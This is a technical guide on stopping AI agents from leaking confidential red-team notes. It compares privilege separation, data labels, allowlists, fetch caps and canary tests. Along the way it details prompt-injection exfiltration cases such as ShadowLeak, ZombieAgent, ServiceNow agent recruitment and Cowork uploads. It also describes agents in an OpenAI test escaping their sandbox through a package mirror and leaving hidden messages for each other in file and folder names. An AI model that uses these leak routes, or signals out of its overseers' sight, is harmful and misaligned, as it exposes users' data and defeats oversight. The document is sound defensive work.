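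The best direct test of fixed-choice results comes from other kinds of work. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues let a reading model return only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. In one experiment, an agent that could see the user's private calendar arranged meetings by email, and a hostile correspondent asked it for the calendar's contents. The ordinary agent, which used GPT-4o, disclosed private details in 63% of the email threads. In the split version, one model read the emails and passed on only time slots from a fixed list. This version leaked nothing, and without an attack it arranged 91% of meetings successfully, compared with 90% for the ordinary agent.

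In that experiment, the model that read the hostile emails never saw the calendar, so the fixed choices only had to keep the emails' instructions from reaching the agent with tools. For a red team, the fixed choices also have to keep the notes from leaking through the answers.

### How much a fixed choice can carry

A hijacked reader can still hide information in its choices. This information is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among *N* values carries at most log₂ *N* bits. Eight categories and four severities make 32 combinations, so the reader can pass on at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits per note, or 2,000 bits for 400 notes.

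An answer with 32 possible values can encode any of the 26 letters or six punctuation marks. If one copy of the reader saw every note, planted text could make it spell one character with each answer, revealing 400 characters in total, or two-thirds of one note. A separate copy for each note can reveal at most one character of that note.

| What the reader may return for each note | Most it can carry per note | Most for 400 notes |
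|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 400 bits |
| Category and severity | 5 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Category, severity and a score from 0 to 10 | About 8.5 bits | About 3,400 bits |
| Category, severity and a 200-character comment | About 1,005 bits | About 402,000 bits |

The last row assumes 5 bits for each character. A developer might add short comments to see why the reader chose a severity, but 400 comments of 200 characters hold 80,000 characters, a third of all the notes. The reader could also copy a payload into a comment. The sender would then read the payload and have the tools to obey it, reopening the path that the split closed. The reader can still write its reasons on a private page of the platform, provided that only people read them.

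Numbers also need limits. Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers because a number can't express an instruction, but a long enough number can encode an entire secret note. A score from 0 to 10 carries about 3.5 bits, while a number of unlimited length can carry any amount of information.

Repeated sorting also raises the limit. If the reader sorts every note again each week and its answers can change, the limit for a year is 104,000 bits, enough to spell out about 35 notes. A team that sorts each note once and reuses the stored answer stays at 2,000 bits. It can reduce that to at most about 157 bits by giving the sender only the number of notes in each of the 32 combinations, since those counts don't show which note received which answer.

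Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that someone who watches an agent's tool calls can learn from their order and timing. If a sender posts an alert the moment a critical finding appears, observers learn when the red team found something. Posting at the same hour every day avoids this.

Bits measure how much information gets out, not how much harm it does. If one of the eight categories were "language switching", a single answer marked critical could reveal the weakness in the Larkspur example. Broad categories such as "privacy" or "harmful content" are safer, even though they carry the same number of bits.

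### When the reader can ask another agent to act

Taking tools away from the agent that reads achieves little if it can ask for help from another agent that still has them. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support tickets and other records.

ServiceNow's AI agents can find each other and share work. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He put instructions in a ticket and waited for an administrator to have an agent process it. That agent's job was to read and categorise tickets, but it followed his instructions and recruited a better-equipped agent. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection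 against prompt injection was on during the attack. Costello could also get data out by email where the agents could send it.

Nobody had deliberately connected the two agents. By default, agents that a company deploys to the same assistant join the same team and can see each other. The two agents also worked with the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, at least until early 2026. Its reasoning is understandable, since the product offers agents that specialise and cooperate. AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring such agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the two companies agree about what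 happened and disagree about who should prevent it.

AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams by task and having a person approve any tool that sends email or changes records. A red team needs a stricter rule for the agent that reads, which should have no way to communicate with other agents, even indirectly, such as through shared memory or comments on the platform.

Notes can also leak if the sender is allowed to ask the reader its own yes-or-no questions. A web page that hijacks the sender could make it ask about a note one character at a time. Five questions identify one of 32 characters, so 3,000 questions would extract a 600-character note, and an agent can ask them quickly. The team should therefore write the questions itself and let the program ask each one only once.

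*Kaer* (2026) uses a similar restriction in a system where a planner coordinates several agents that it can't fully trust. When an agent fails at its step, the planner receives only a reported condition and uses it to revise the plan. Separate software then accepts the new plan only if it meets the policies for the task and for each agent.

### Labels that let software refuse to send

The split suits jobs that a team can describe in advance. For more varied work, a system can attach labels to data and check them whenever an agent tries to send something.

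Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines labels with the dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text, such as an email address in a message. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a rule written in code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

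The labels help stop an attack that the two models alone don't prevent. Planted text can't add a step to a program that the planner has already written, but it can change the data that a step uses. If the program sends a message to an address found in an email, an attacker can supply the address. The label marks the address as coming from an untrusted source, so the rule can block it.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses similar labels. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. Say that Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one red-team note, and Ben, Chloe and Dev another. Only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If the agent tries to post that summary in a channel that includes Dev, FIDES blocks the post. It also blocks any web request containing part of the summary, because the site's owner is not on the list of readers.

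This check doesn't examine the wording, so an attacker gains nothing by having the agent reword, translate or encode a note. The filters described earlier failed on these changes. The check does depend on someone correctly recording who may read each note, and on the software knowing who can see each channel.

FIDES has two main rules. An important action is allowed only if trusted data led to it, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. In the Microsoft team's later tests, a message could go out if it satisfied either rule, on the reasoning that a decision based on trusted data is probably deliberate. This is risky for red-team notes because FIDES can hold a note in a variable, a named container that the planner passes along without reading. The planner then still counts as trusted, so if it picks the wrong channel by mistake, the software lets the note through. A red team should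 enforce the rule about readers on every send.

Labels can also spread too far. A model mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption is that each output depends on every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how every piece of data then ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In a benchmark with a rule against acting on untrusted data, it blocked all 34 attack calls, but it dropped the labels from a small share of the attack data. A red team has little to gain from taking that risk, because nearly everything in its archive deserves the same strict label anyway.

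### What the protection costs in finished tasks

The main objection to these designs is that they make agents less useful. Meta published no measurements for its rule, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the loss for each design qualitatively. Other researchers measured the loss by testing FIDES and a newer system called ELBA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted attacks.

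| Design | Tasks | Model | Completed without protection | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-choice split | Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Fixed-choice split | Arranging meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixed-choice split | Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| FIDES | Office work | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES | Travel | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 41.0% |
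| FIDES | Banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES | Slack | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| ELBA | Slack, during attacks | Four models from 2026 | 67% to 76% | 40% to 48% |

Attacks that had worked on the unprotected agents stopped working in every row. For FIDES, successful attacks fell from 152 to zero.

The split did not reduce performance where a few numbers or time slots captured everything the agent needed. Performance fell most on bug fixing, where the reader reduced each report to a bug category, a scope and a list of places in the code. Jacob and colleagues say it dropped because real bug reports often explain the problem in ordinary prose. Red-team findings would lose detail in the same way. A reader can report that a note describes a critical privacy failure, but it can't use a fixed list to convey the unusual sequence of steps that causes it.

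FIDES's completion rate dropped most on tasks where the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next, such as following the instructions in a file. These made up about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. Better models recover part of the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. They put the loss for FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%, but note that, to be safe, an unprotected agent needs a person to approve its important actions. In their tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action finished 24.3% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own system, PRUDENTIA.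 PRUDENTIA tells the planner the rules so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested ELBA with recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. ELBA lets the reading agent keep its tools but lowers its permissions once it reads untrusted data. With these rules on, it completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. The models resisted all 105 of the benchmark's ordinary attacks even without the rules, so the researchers simulated a complete hijack by making the reading agents follow the attacker's text. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without the rules and none with them. The table shows that the rules still prevent some tasks from being completed, even with better models.

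Agents that operate a computer through its screen face the same trade-off. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that planning every step in advance works better than expected for them, and that the main limit is tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), a newer design completed 36 of 86 tasks, while an earlier dual-LLM system completed 22.

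No one appears to have measured how much removing outbound tools hinders red-team work. The effect probably depends on the job, since sorting notes resembles the shopping and calendar tests, while explaining a finding resembles bug fixing.

### Which jobs survive the split

| Job | With the split | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sort notes by category and severity | Works | Checks a sample |
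| Post weekly totals to the team chat | Works | Nothing |
| Summarise findings for the red team | Works if the summary stays on the platform | Reads it there as plain text |
| Match new bug reports to known weaknesses | Works, with a note number or "none" as the answer | Replies to the person who sent the report |
| Check whether a weakness is already public | Works only on material downloaded beforehand | Runs any live search |
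| Send a full finding to the model's developer | Fails | Reads the finding and sends it |

Matching bug reports to the notes needs care, even though choosing one of 400 notes or "none" conveys less than 9 bits. If the sender automatically told strangers that a weakness was already known, an outsider could submit guesses and learn which ones the team had found. Even a one-bit reply could be valuable, because the outsider would choose the questions. A person should answer, or the sender should give every reporter the same reply.

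Passing on the result by hand is less work for a person than approving individual tool calls. The team in the earlier estimate faced 150 approvals a day. If each of its five daily runs instead ends in one summary, a person makes five decisions a day, each about a finished text they can read in full.

PRUDENTIA also has a shortcut that lets a person endorse a piece of untrusted data, which the system then treats as trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, a single endorsement of an email containing ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. The shortcut suits red-team notes badly, because a note may contain a working attack and the agent could act on it once the note is endorsed. The researchers left out the equivalent shortcut for secrecy, a single decision that would make private data free to share, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation. PRUDENTIA instead asks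 a person to approve each send. For an unfixed weakness, that person has to know who will receive the details and whether the developer has had time to fix the weakness.

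## Limiting the links and tools that must stay

A red team's agent needs a live connection for some jobs, such as checking every night whether a weakness has become public or posting an alert without waiting for a person. The team can limit that connection with rules that ordinary software enforces, so they still apply if planted text fools the model. These rules vary a lot in strength, and most have already failed in a real system.

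### No network, or a saved copy of the web

An agent with no network connection can't send notes out, even when a colleague tells it to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but told Claude to send the employee's cloud keys to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. The defences against prompt injection depend on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the leak.

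An agent can still read the web without a live connection if it uses saved pages. OpenAI offers this as an optional setting in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, browsing then draws only on stored copies, ChatGPT stops retrieving images from the web, and Deep Research and agent mode are off. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that no live requests from browsing leave OpenAI's own network, so the owner of a page doesn't learn that anyone opened it. Because saved pages may be old or missing, an agent could check whether a weakness was public last month but not whether someone posted it this morning.

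The setting doesn't automatically disable connected apps in company workspaces, so an agent with a connector to the ML platform could still write to it. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI says data could still get out through apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

An AI agent can escape through a package mirror that stays connected. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package mirror, the only connection their test environment allowed.

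Before that, in May, agents in separate runs had begun leaving each other messages in files on the mirror, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They didn't need a flaw because they shared a login that could write to the mirror. In early July OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. Days later, agents were passing messages again, this time in folder names. An agent that summarises notes is much less likely to attack its mirror, but planted text could direct it to write to one. A team can avoid the problem by installing the packages before the agent starts and then disconnecting the mirror.

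### Allowlists and the strangers on allowed sites

An allowlist stops software from contacting any server that the team hasn't listed. In the experiments described earlier, allowlists cut leaks to zero, but those attackers collected data on their own servers, which weren't on the list. Researchers attacking commercial products have repeatedly found a listed site that they could use themselves. Most of these examples come from posts by Willison, who collects such cases.

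| Product | Allowed destination | What an outsider could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Writer.com, 2023 | CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network | Host a page and read the requests it received |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Any address under google.com | Run a script that recorded requests |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | Register it |
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | A site for logging web requests | Read the log |
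| Superhuman, 2026 | Google's document site | Collect data through a Google Form |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Anthropic's own service for developers | Receive files in their own account |

The Writer.com case shows how easily an allowed hosting service defeats the rule. Writer's assistant could summarise web pages and read a customer's private documents. It displayed outside images only from approved domains, but one of these was CloudFront, which hosts content for anyone who pays. Willison recounts that hidden text on a web page made the assistant load an image from an attacker's CloudFront address, with part of a private document in the request. Writer first replied that this wasn't a security issue, but seems to have fixed it within two weeks.

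Anthropic ran into a harder version of the problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so Anthropic couldn't take them off the list of approved destinations. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The software that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because they were going to an approved destination.

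Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits everything anyone can do at that address. Anthropic's fix was a program that inspects requests to its service and passes only those that carry the session's own credentials.

The same weakness probably affects hosted ML platforms. An agent that reads notes on Hugging Face or W&B needs access to the site, where anyone can open an account. An attacker could plant text containing their own key, and the agent could then use it to write the notes to the attacker's project. OpenAI's technical report describes a related case from May 2026, in which agents whose only route to the web was a controlled cache used other people's exposed keys to create a Hugging Face repository. A team can guard against this by keeping its platform key in a separate program that adds the key to each request and rejects requests carrying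 any other key. The program should also limit requests to the team's own project, since the team's key may be able to create public repositories.

Before adding a site to the allowlist, a team should ask whether a stranger could see what a visitor sends there, perhaps through a form, a hosted page or a public comment. The software that enforces the allowlist must also check every step of a redirect.

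### Addresses that were public before the conversation

Strict allowlists make an agent less useful on the open web, and OpenAI argues that the constant warnings they cause teach people to click without thinking. In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule that applies to the exact address instead of the whole site. A crawler, a program that finds and records web pages, builds an index of public addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address on its own, software checks whether that exact address is in the index.

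Suppose planted text makes an agent add a red-team note to a web address. The crawler can't have recorded this new address earlier, so the software finds no match and stops the automatic request, however the agent encoded the note.

The guarantee covers only new information in the address. It would not cover a note that had already leaked into a public address, which could happen on the shopping sites described earlier because they turn searches into lasting pages. OpenAI also points out that a page in the index may still contain false or harmful text.

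When an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another source or asks the user to decide. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT asks, it shows the user the information that would be sent. This safeguard works only if the user reads that information. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, which suggests that people rarely refuse, though it doesn't prove carelessness because most of the requests were presumably harmless. An agent that works overnight should block unknown addresses instead of asking.

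Red teams have to watch for another exception, which covers addresses that users supply. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT appears to treat any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of the chat. Someone who pastes in a transcript could therefore approve every address in it, including an attacker's. Willison (2025) raised the same concern about Claude's page-fetching tool, because many applications insert outside text into what the model receives as the user's message.

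The main gap is that the agent still chooses which public address to open. An attacker who owns two old, indexed pages could plant text telling the agent to open one if the notes mention a certain weakness and the other if they don't. Both addresses pass the check, and the attacker's server records which one the agent opened. Embrace The Red notes that a large website probably already has enough indexed pages to assign one to each letter and digit, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this trick.

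### Addresses the agent may open but not alter

A looser rule lets the agent open any address it finds, as long as the agent doesn't change the address. OpenAI adopted this rule after an attack called ShadowLeak and found within months that it wasn't enough.

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT accounts connected to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked Deep Research to work through the inbox, the agent added private details to the attacker's web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company could not have seen it on its own network. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

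OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from altering a link's address before opening it, even when told to. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this rule. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in sequence. Radware reported this on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

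OpenAI published its account of the index check the following month. Radware doesn't say what the December fix changed, so it may not have been the index check. The check does make an attack like ZombieAgent harder, because newly created addresses won't be in the index. The attacker would first have to get them indexed, or use pages that already are.

Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages had a similar weakness until July 2026. Willison (2026) explains that Claude was supposed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. The tool also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched, and the researcher Ayush Paul built a site that exploited this. Its pages offered links letter by letter, and Claude followed the ones that spelled out what it remembered about the user, which gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed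 the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the page to check it would have seen nothing odd.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Its fix stops the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. An agent can still read a search result, but it cannot open the report that the result links to unless the user supplies the address. This makes it harder for a red team to check whether a weakness is public, though a person can open the few links that matter.

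### How much a choice of address can carry

The earlier calculation in bits also applies to web addresses. If an outsider can see which of *N* addresses the agent opens, each fetch carries at most log₂ *N* bits. With 1,000 addresses, that is about 10 bits.

In a 600-character note written with 26 letters, ten digits and a space, each character carries log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. The note comes to about 3,100 bits, which the agent would need about 314 fetches to send. If software limits the agent to 20 fetches, at most about 200 bits get out, enough for 38 characters.

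| Addresses an outsider can watch | Bits per fetch | Fetches needed for one note | Characters sent in 20 fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3,126 | 3 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 600 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 314 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 157 | 76 |

Compression raises the figures in the last column. Ordinary English is redundant enough that a good compressor needs perhaps two bits per character, so 200 bits could hold about 100 characters, enough for a sentence naming a product and its weakness. Getting the agent to compress text reliably is harder than getting it to spell the text out, but an agent with a code sandbox could run a program to do it.

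How much a fetch can leak depends on how many addresses an outsider can watch, which may be far fewer than the number the agent may open. If the agent can visit a million pages but the attacker owns only two of them, the attacker learns little more from a fetch than which of the two the agent opened, if either. The team can therefore gain more by removing sites that outsiders control than by shortening the list of allowed sites in general.

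As with replies to bug reports, one bit can be enough to tell an outsider whether the team has found a particular weakness. Access keys are also short enough to leak. An agent choosing among 1,000 addresses could send a random 128-bit key in 13 fetches, well under the cap, giving an outsider access to everything the key covers. The cap protects long notes much better than it protects keys, which is a good reason to keep keys out of anything the agent can read.

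An outsider can also learn from the agent's choices without ordering it to leak anything. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a website that offers an agent links on different topics. When the agent opens the one that suits its task, the site offers narrower topics within it. In the paper's example, an agent researching influenza in children reaches the site through a reference link planted on a medical page. It picks biological mechanisms over clinical outcomes, and then immune response over disease development, so the site's owner learns what that part of the research is about.

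In a test with four links, one request revealed the agent's interest correctly in 93.8% of the trials that produced a request. The order and timing of requests were less reliable signals, at 67.9% and 58.6%. Liang and colleagues then ran the full attack on four agents with three models, using 500 questions from the StackExchange help sites. They scored how well it recovered the concepts in each question from 0 to 1, with missed concepts and wrong guesses both lowering the score. The attack averaged 0.89, using about six or seven probes per question. Four existing defences, including FIDES, each lowered the score by no more than 0.03.

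The secret in these tests was the user's question rather than a stored note. But a red-team agent investigating an unfixed weakness faces much the same risk, because the links it chooses depend on what it has read. The attacker must get a link onto a page the agent visits, which would be harder if the agent could visit only listed sites.

In Liang and colleagues' remedy, the agent downloads a fixed number of pages, selected without using private information, and then picks the useful ones from the local copy. This cut the score to 0.39 without extra calls to the model, but the attacker still learned something. A red team could go further with the one-way switch described earlier, because an agent that searches only pages downloaded in advance never shows an outsider which one it chose.

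### Images, previews and messages to colleagues

Rules about which pages an agent may fetch don't cover requests made by the program that displays its answer. Blocking outside images and link previews prevents a leak when someone opens a message, but not when they click a link.

Companies have set this block at different strengths. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from showing images from untrusted domains, while Amazon stopped its Q assistant from writing links at all. OpenAI took a weaker approach in December 2023, checking each image for safety before displaying it, but its iPhone app lacked the check at first. A single overlooked app can leave the channel open, and so can a faulty check. GrafanaGhost got past one by passing off an outside address as internal.

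Link previews need a separate setting. Willison (2024) explains that an app that posts to Slack can turn them off for its own messages, but must do so in each request. If the agent writes that request, planted text could cause it to leave previews on. The team should have a fixed program post the message and let the agent write only the message's text.

Fixing the recipient of an agent's messages doesn't guarantee that only the recipient gets the data. Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork normally asks before it sends an email or a Teams message, but not when the recipient is the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) shows how an attacker could use this exception to steal files. When the user asked for a recap of the week, planted instructions in a skill file caused the agent to send the user a Teams message with outside images. The image addresses contained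 download links for the user's files. When the user opened Teams, the images loaded and the links went to the attacker. Anyone with a link could download the file without logging in.

The attack worked in all five trials, but PromptArmor ran them in its own setup, so the result is little evidence of how often attackers have tried it. The test does show that a fixed recipient guarantees who receives the message but not what the recipient's app does with it. The team should also require plain text. Scheduled jobs increase the risk, since a weekly recap is the kind of task a team would automate.

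A channel that must stay may also have readers the team has forgotten. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in an internal Slack channel until someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. They then added a canary to the thread to detect whether an agent picked it up.

### Caps on the number of requests

Claude's page-fetching tool lets developers set a maximum number of uses. Such a cap limits total leakage only if something else limits how much each request can carry. If the agent can write its own addresses of 2,000 characters each, 20 fetches could carry 66 complete notes. If it must choose from 1,000 fixed addresses, 20 fetches could carry 38 characters in total.

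The team must also decide when the fetch count resets. In the earlier example, the agent runs five times a day. A cap of 20 fetches per run allows 100 a day, so an attacker could collect the 314 fetches needed for one note by the fourth day. A cap of 20 per week would stretch this to 16 weeks, but a payload stored in the notes can last that long. Radware also showed that an attacker can plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that the leak continues in later conversations.

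Embrace The Red suggests a related limit, in which software refuses to open the same address twice in a session, or saves a copy and reuses it so that the attacker never sees the repeats. This would disrupt a simple attack that spells words with one address per letter, but it hardly changes the theoretical limit on how much can leak. Over 20 fetches, a ban on repeats lowers that limit from 104 bits to 95 with 37 addresses, and by less than one bit with 1,000. Radware's attack already had several addresses for each symbol, so a ban would have slowed it but might not have stopped it.

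A cap on outgoing data is most useful for limiting how much an attacker can steal and for making an attack last long enough for someone to notice, but it does little to protect a secret that fits in one bit.

### What to allow for each tool

OpenAI advises administrators using Lockdown Mode to avoid any action whose effects an outsider might see, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that the effects stay hidden. This is a workable test for each tool that writes something. Posting to a private project can pass, but publishing a dataset can't, because the purpose of publishing is to let others see the data.

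The table below shows how the hypothetical team with 400 notes could apply the test. It assumes the split between a reader and a sender described earlier, so the agent that posts to chat never sees the notes.

| Tool | What to allow | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Copies saved before the agent opens the notes. If it must browse live, exact public addresses on listed sites, with a weekly cap | With live browsing, up to about 10 bits per fetch if an outsider can watch 1,000 addresses |
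| Web search | Searches of the saved copies, with a person running any live search | Whatever the person types |
| ML platform | Reading one project and writing to one private page shown as plain text, through a program that holds the key | Misleading summaries, to colleagues |
| Team chat | Totals at a fixed hour, in plain text, posted by a program with previews turned off | The totals, to everyone in the channel and any agents that read it |
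| Bug tracker | Reading reports, with a person writing the replies | Whatever the person reveals |
| Code sandbox | Running programs without a network | Whatever its remaining services accept |
| Package mirror | Packages chosen in advance, with no write access and no forwarding of unknown names. Disconnect it if possible | The choice of package, to the mirror's operator, and more if the software has a flaw |
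| Dataset publishing | Nothing. The agent has no login that can publish, and a person checks each upload and its visibility | Whatever the person publishes |

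## Testing the cut and responding to a leak

The limits on each tool work only if someone has set them up correctly, and one overlooked setting can undo them. Before the agent opens a real note, a team can test the limits by trying to leak fake notes.

### Trying every exit

The test needs a copy of the whole arrangement, with the same connectors, tools, model and display pages as the real one.

1. Create a second project on the platform, and give the agent a key that can't open the real one. Otherwise a test that finds a leak could also cause one.
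2. Fill the project with harmless notes about a product that doesn't exist, each with its own canaries. A few should also contain planted instructions like those in the team's archive, altered to point to a test server. This is a computer outside the team's network that the team controls and that records every request it receives.
3. Run the test once with the exits open. The canaries should arrive. If they don't, the test is broken and silence later on would prove nothing.
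4. Close the exits. Try each one on the map by calling the tool directly, with no model involved, and then by telling the agent, as its user, to send a note out.
5. Judge each result by the network records and the test server's log.

The direct order in step 4 takes the model's judgement out of the test as far as possible. If the agent still refuses, the team learns how the model behaves but not whether the exit is closed. That trial should count as "not applicable", like the untested safety criteria in the Singapore and Korean tests, and the team should use the direct call to the tool to determine whether the exit is closed.

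| Exit | What to try | Where a leak would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Open a page on the test server with a canary in its address | Test server's log |
| Name lookup | Look up a made-up name under a domain the team owns | Log of the domain's name server |
| Image in a report | Save a report with an image from the test server, then have a colleague open it | Test server's log |
| Link preview | Post a link to the test server in the team chat | Test server's log |
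| Package mirror | Request a package whose name is a canary | Logs of the mirror and any registry behind it |
| Dataset publishing | Create a public dataset of invented notes | The platform, viewed from an account outside the team |

Several of these requests, such as link previews and page visits by an agent that another company hosts, never cross the team's network. A firewall log would miss them, so the team needs the test server as well.

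The agent's account of the run is not evidence that nothing leaked, since the answers looked harmless in nearly all the successful attacks in *Silent Egress*. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who also check results without the agent's answer. They can't see it, so they plant text meant to make the agent run a command and then look for a separate signal that the command ran.

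### Which canaries to plant

A canary identifies the source of a leak only if the team has put that canary in only one place. If the same marker is in 400 notes, finding it elsewhere shows that something leaked, but not which note leaked or by what route.

A random phrase is enough for the team's own test, because the team can search its own logs for it. On the live platform, the team can't search a thief's logs, so the canary itself has to trigger an alert. A web address can do this when someone opens it. So can a bait key, which looks like a real login for a cloud account and sends an alert when someone tries it. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (September 2026) reported leaving such keys on a group of decoy servers. Thieves took 53 of them over six days and tried to use each within ten seconds of stealing it.

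An opened address is weaker evidence than a used key because chat previews and security scanners open addresses automatically. A visit may mean only that some program saw the text. Neither canary is triggered if a thief only reads a note. Someone who wants the unfixed weakness has no reason to touch a bait key beside it, so an untriggered canary is weak evidence that the notes are still private.

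### What a search for the canary misses

Searching outgoing traffic for the canary's text catches an agent that copies a note word for word. Like the filters described earlier, this search misses a note that the agent has encoded, split, translated or reworded. It also misses attacks like ZombieAgent, which leak data through which address the agent contacts.

The destination is also the easiest thing to check. Any request to a server off the allowlist fails the test, whatever it contains. The number, size and timing of requests can leak information too. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, researchers inferred what users had asked their agents from only the network addresses visited and the times of the visits. The agents visited 70 to 140 domains per user request, far more than a person would, which gave the observer a lot of data.

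To detect paraphrased leaks, the team can plant an invented fact instead of a string. For example, one of the notes might say that the fictional product gives wrong dosages after a user mentions lighthouses. Nobody would write that by accident, so a reader can recognise it in any wording or language. If there are many runs to check, a second model can do the reading, seeing only the outgoing traffic, like the observer in MosaicLeaks.

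Comparing paired runs can find leaks that contain no readable text. The team makes two copies of the notes that differ in a single fact, such as whether one weakness is critical, and runs the agent on each copy 20 times. If the agent opens a certain public page in 18 runs with the copy that calls the weakness critical and in only three with the other, the page's owner can guess the severity from the visits. The repeats are necessary because a model's behaviour varies even on identical input.

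### How many clean runs are enough

A team that has removed a tool can verify the cut by inspection. It lists the tools the running agent actually receives, the agent's login permissions and the network rules. It then checks that a few calls that should now be blocked do fail, since hundreds of trials would add little.

The inspection has to include other routes to the same data. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports an incident in which a company's MCP connector appeared to block an AI assistant from internal pages. An employee asked whether a new access token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Inspecting only the connector would have missed that route.

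If the tool remains and the team relies on the model to refuse, it can only sample the model's behaviour. By the formula given earlier, if each trial independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest leak rate that the clean result still leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

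| Trials with no leak | Leak rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a leak, the leak rate is probably below 1% per trial. The hypothetical team runs its agent 150 times a month, so if every run met an attack that worked 1% of the time, the chance of at least one leak that month would still be 78%. To show that the monthly chance is below 5%, the team would need to show a rate below about 0.034% per run, which would take nearly 8,800 trials without a leak.

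The calculation also covers only the attacks the team tried. If an outsider adapts the wording, no number of clean trials with the old attacks can put an upper bound on how often the new ones cause a leak.

Trials can also easily fail to be independent. Thirty attacks repeated ten times each make 300 trials, but if each attack either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing and the team has tested only 30 cases. If none of the 30 works, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such attacks that work is 9.5%.

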